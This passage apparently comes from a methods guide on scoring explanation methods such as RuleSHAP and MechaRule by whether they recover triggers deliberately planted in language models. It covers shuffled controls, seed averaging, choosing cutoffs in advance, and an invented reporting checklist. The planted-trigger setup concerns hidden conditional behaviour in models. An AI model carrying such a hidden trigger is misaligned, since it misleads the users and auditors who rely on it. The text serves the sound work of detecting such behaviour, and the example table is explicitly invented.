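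Such a report is wrong about what was planted, but it may still be true of the model. For example, GPT-4o already tends to write longer answers about common topics. This tendency has the same direction as the univariate trigger and could help a method recover it. The conjunctive trigger links longer answers to uncommon topics, which is the opposite direction, so the tendency cannot explain why a method recovers that trigger.

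Sovrano did not count false alarms in his own runs on unmodified models, though he checked whether the rules extracted from Llama 3.1 8B still worked on new topics. Averaged over length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity, the effect went in the predicted direction for 97% of the rules. This is good evidence that the patterns are stable, but a stable pattern could still lead a method to report a trigger that nobody planted.

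A shuffled control tests only the steps after the shuffling. Sovrano and colleagues used a method called MechaRule to find influential units inside language models. It first extracts rules that divide the inputs into two groups, then searches for units whose removal changes the model's behaviour, and finally extracts a rule for each unit. In one condition, they shuffled the targets before the first step. On held-out data, 124 rules then reached an MCC of 0.70, compared with 399 without shuffling.

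The 124 rules that passed after shuffling may be perfectly good, because the final step used the real effects of removing each unit. They therefore don't show that about a third of the 399 are false. The shuffling mainly reduced the number of units with a rule, from 1,486 to 242, and a larger share of those rules passed (51% compared with 27%). The control therefore supports the claim that a sensible division of the data helps to find units. Testing the MCC cutoff would require shuffling the record of which inputs changed when a unit was removed, and counting how many rules still passed.

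### Seeds, cutoffs and choices made afterwards

RuleSHAP chooses features partly at random as it builds its trees, so running it with a different random seed may give a different ranking. Ten seeds on 14 pairs give 140 results but no new triggers. The scorer should average over the seeds for each pair and then analyse the 14 averages. A trigger that comes first in seven of ten runs gets an average RR@1 of 0.7.

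The language model's answers can also vary. Sovrano set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes answers more repeatable, but Sarkar cites research showing that this does not guarantee identical output. Collecting a second set of answers for some topics would show how much of the variation comes from the language model.

Choosing the cutoff k after seeing the results favours whichever method's list happens to score well at some k. In the running example, the top-k union of the list C, B, A, D has an MCC of 0.78 at k = 1, 1.00 at k = 2, 0.69 at k = 3 and 0.32 at k = 4. A scorer who picked the best k could report a perfect result for a list whose top rule is wrong. The scorer can instead set k in advance based on the intended use, for example as the number of rules an auditor has time to test, or choose k on one set of triggers and report the score on another. A scorer who uses several cutoffs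 should present one as the main result and report the others regardless of their scores.

### A reporting checklist

The example in the table is invented. It compares two explanation methods, P and Q, on 12 planted triggers.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Distinct triggers, pairs and models | 12 triggers with different conditions, one output each, in one language model |
| Excluded pairs | none; the model followed all 12 instructions |
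| Main score, fixed in advance | RR@1 with exact recovery |
| Counts | P ranks 9 of 12 triggers first, Q ranks 5 |
| Gains and losses | both first: 4; only P: 5; only Q: 1; neither: 2 |
| Position of every trigger, P | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 2, missing |
| Position of every trigger, Q | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, missing, missing, 1, 4, missing |
| Test | one-sided, on gains and losses, ties dropped: p = 0.11 |
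| Interval | difference of 0.33, interval 0 to 0.67, from resampling triggers |
| Functional fidelity | four counts for every trigger; MCC of the top rule below 0.5 for 2 triggers with P and 4 with Q |
| Shuffled outputs | no trigger ranked first in 20 shuffled runs of either method |
| No planted trigger | P ranks 1 of the 12 absent triggers first, Q none |
| Repeated runs | 5 seeds; each position is the median of the five |

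This could be reported as an 80% improvement, since 9 is 80% more than 5, and that is close to the 82% claimed for RuleSHAP. But with a p-value of 0.11 and an interval that reaches 0, P may be no better than Q. Testing more triggers could settle the question, though adding seeds would not. With 36 triggers and the same proportions, P would have 15 gains and 3 losses, and the p-value would be 0.004.
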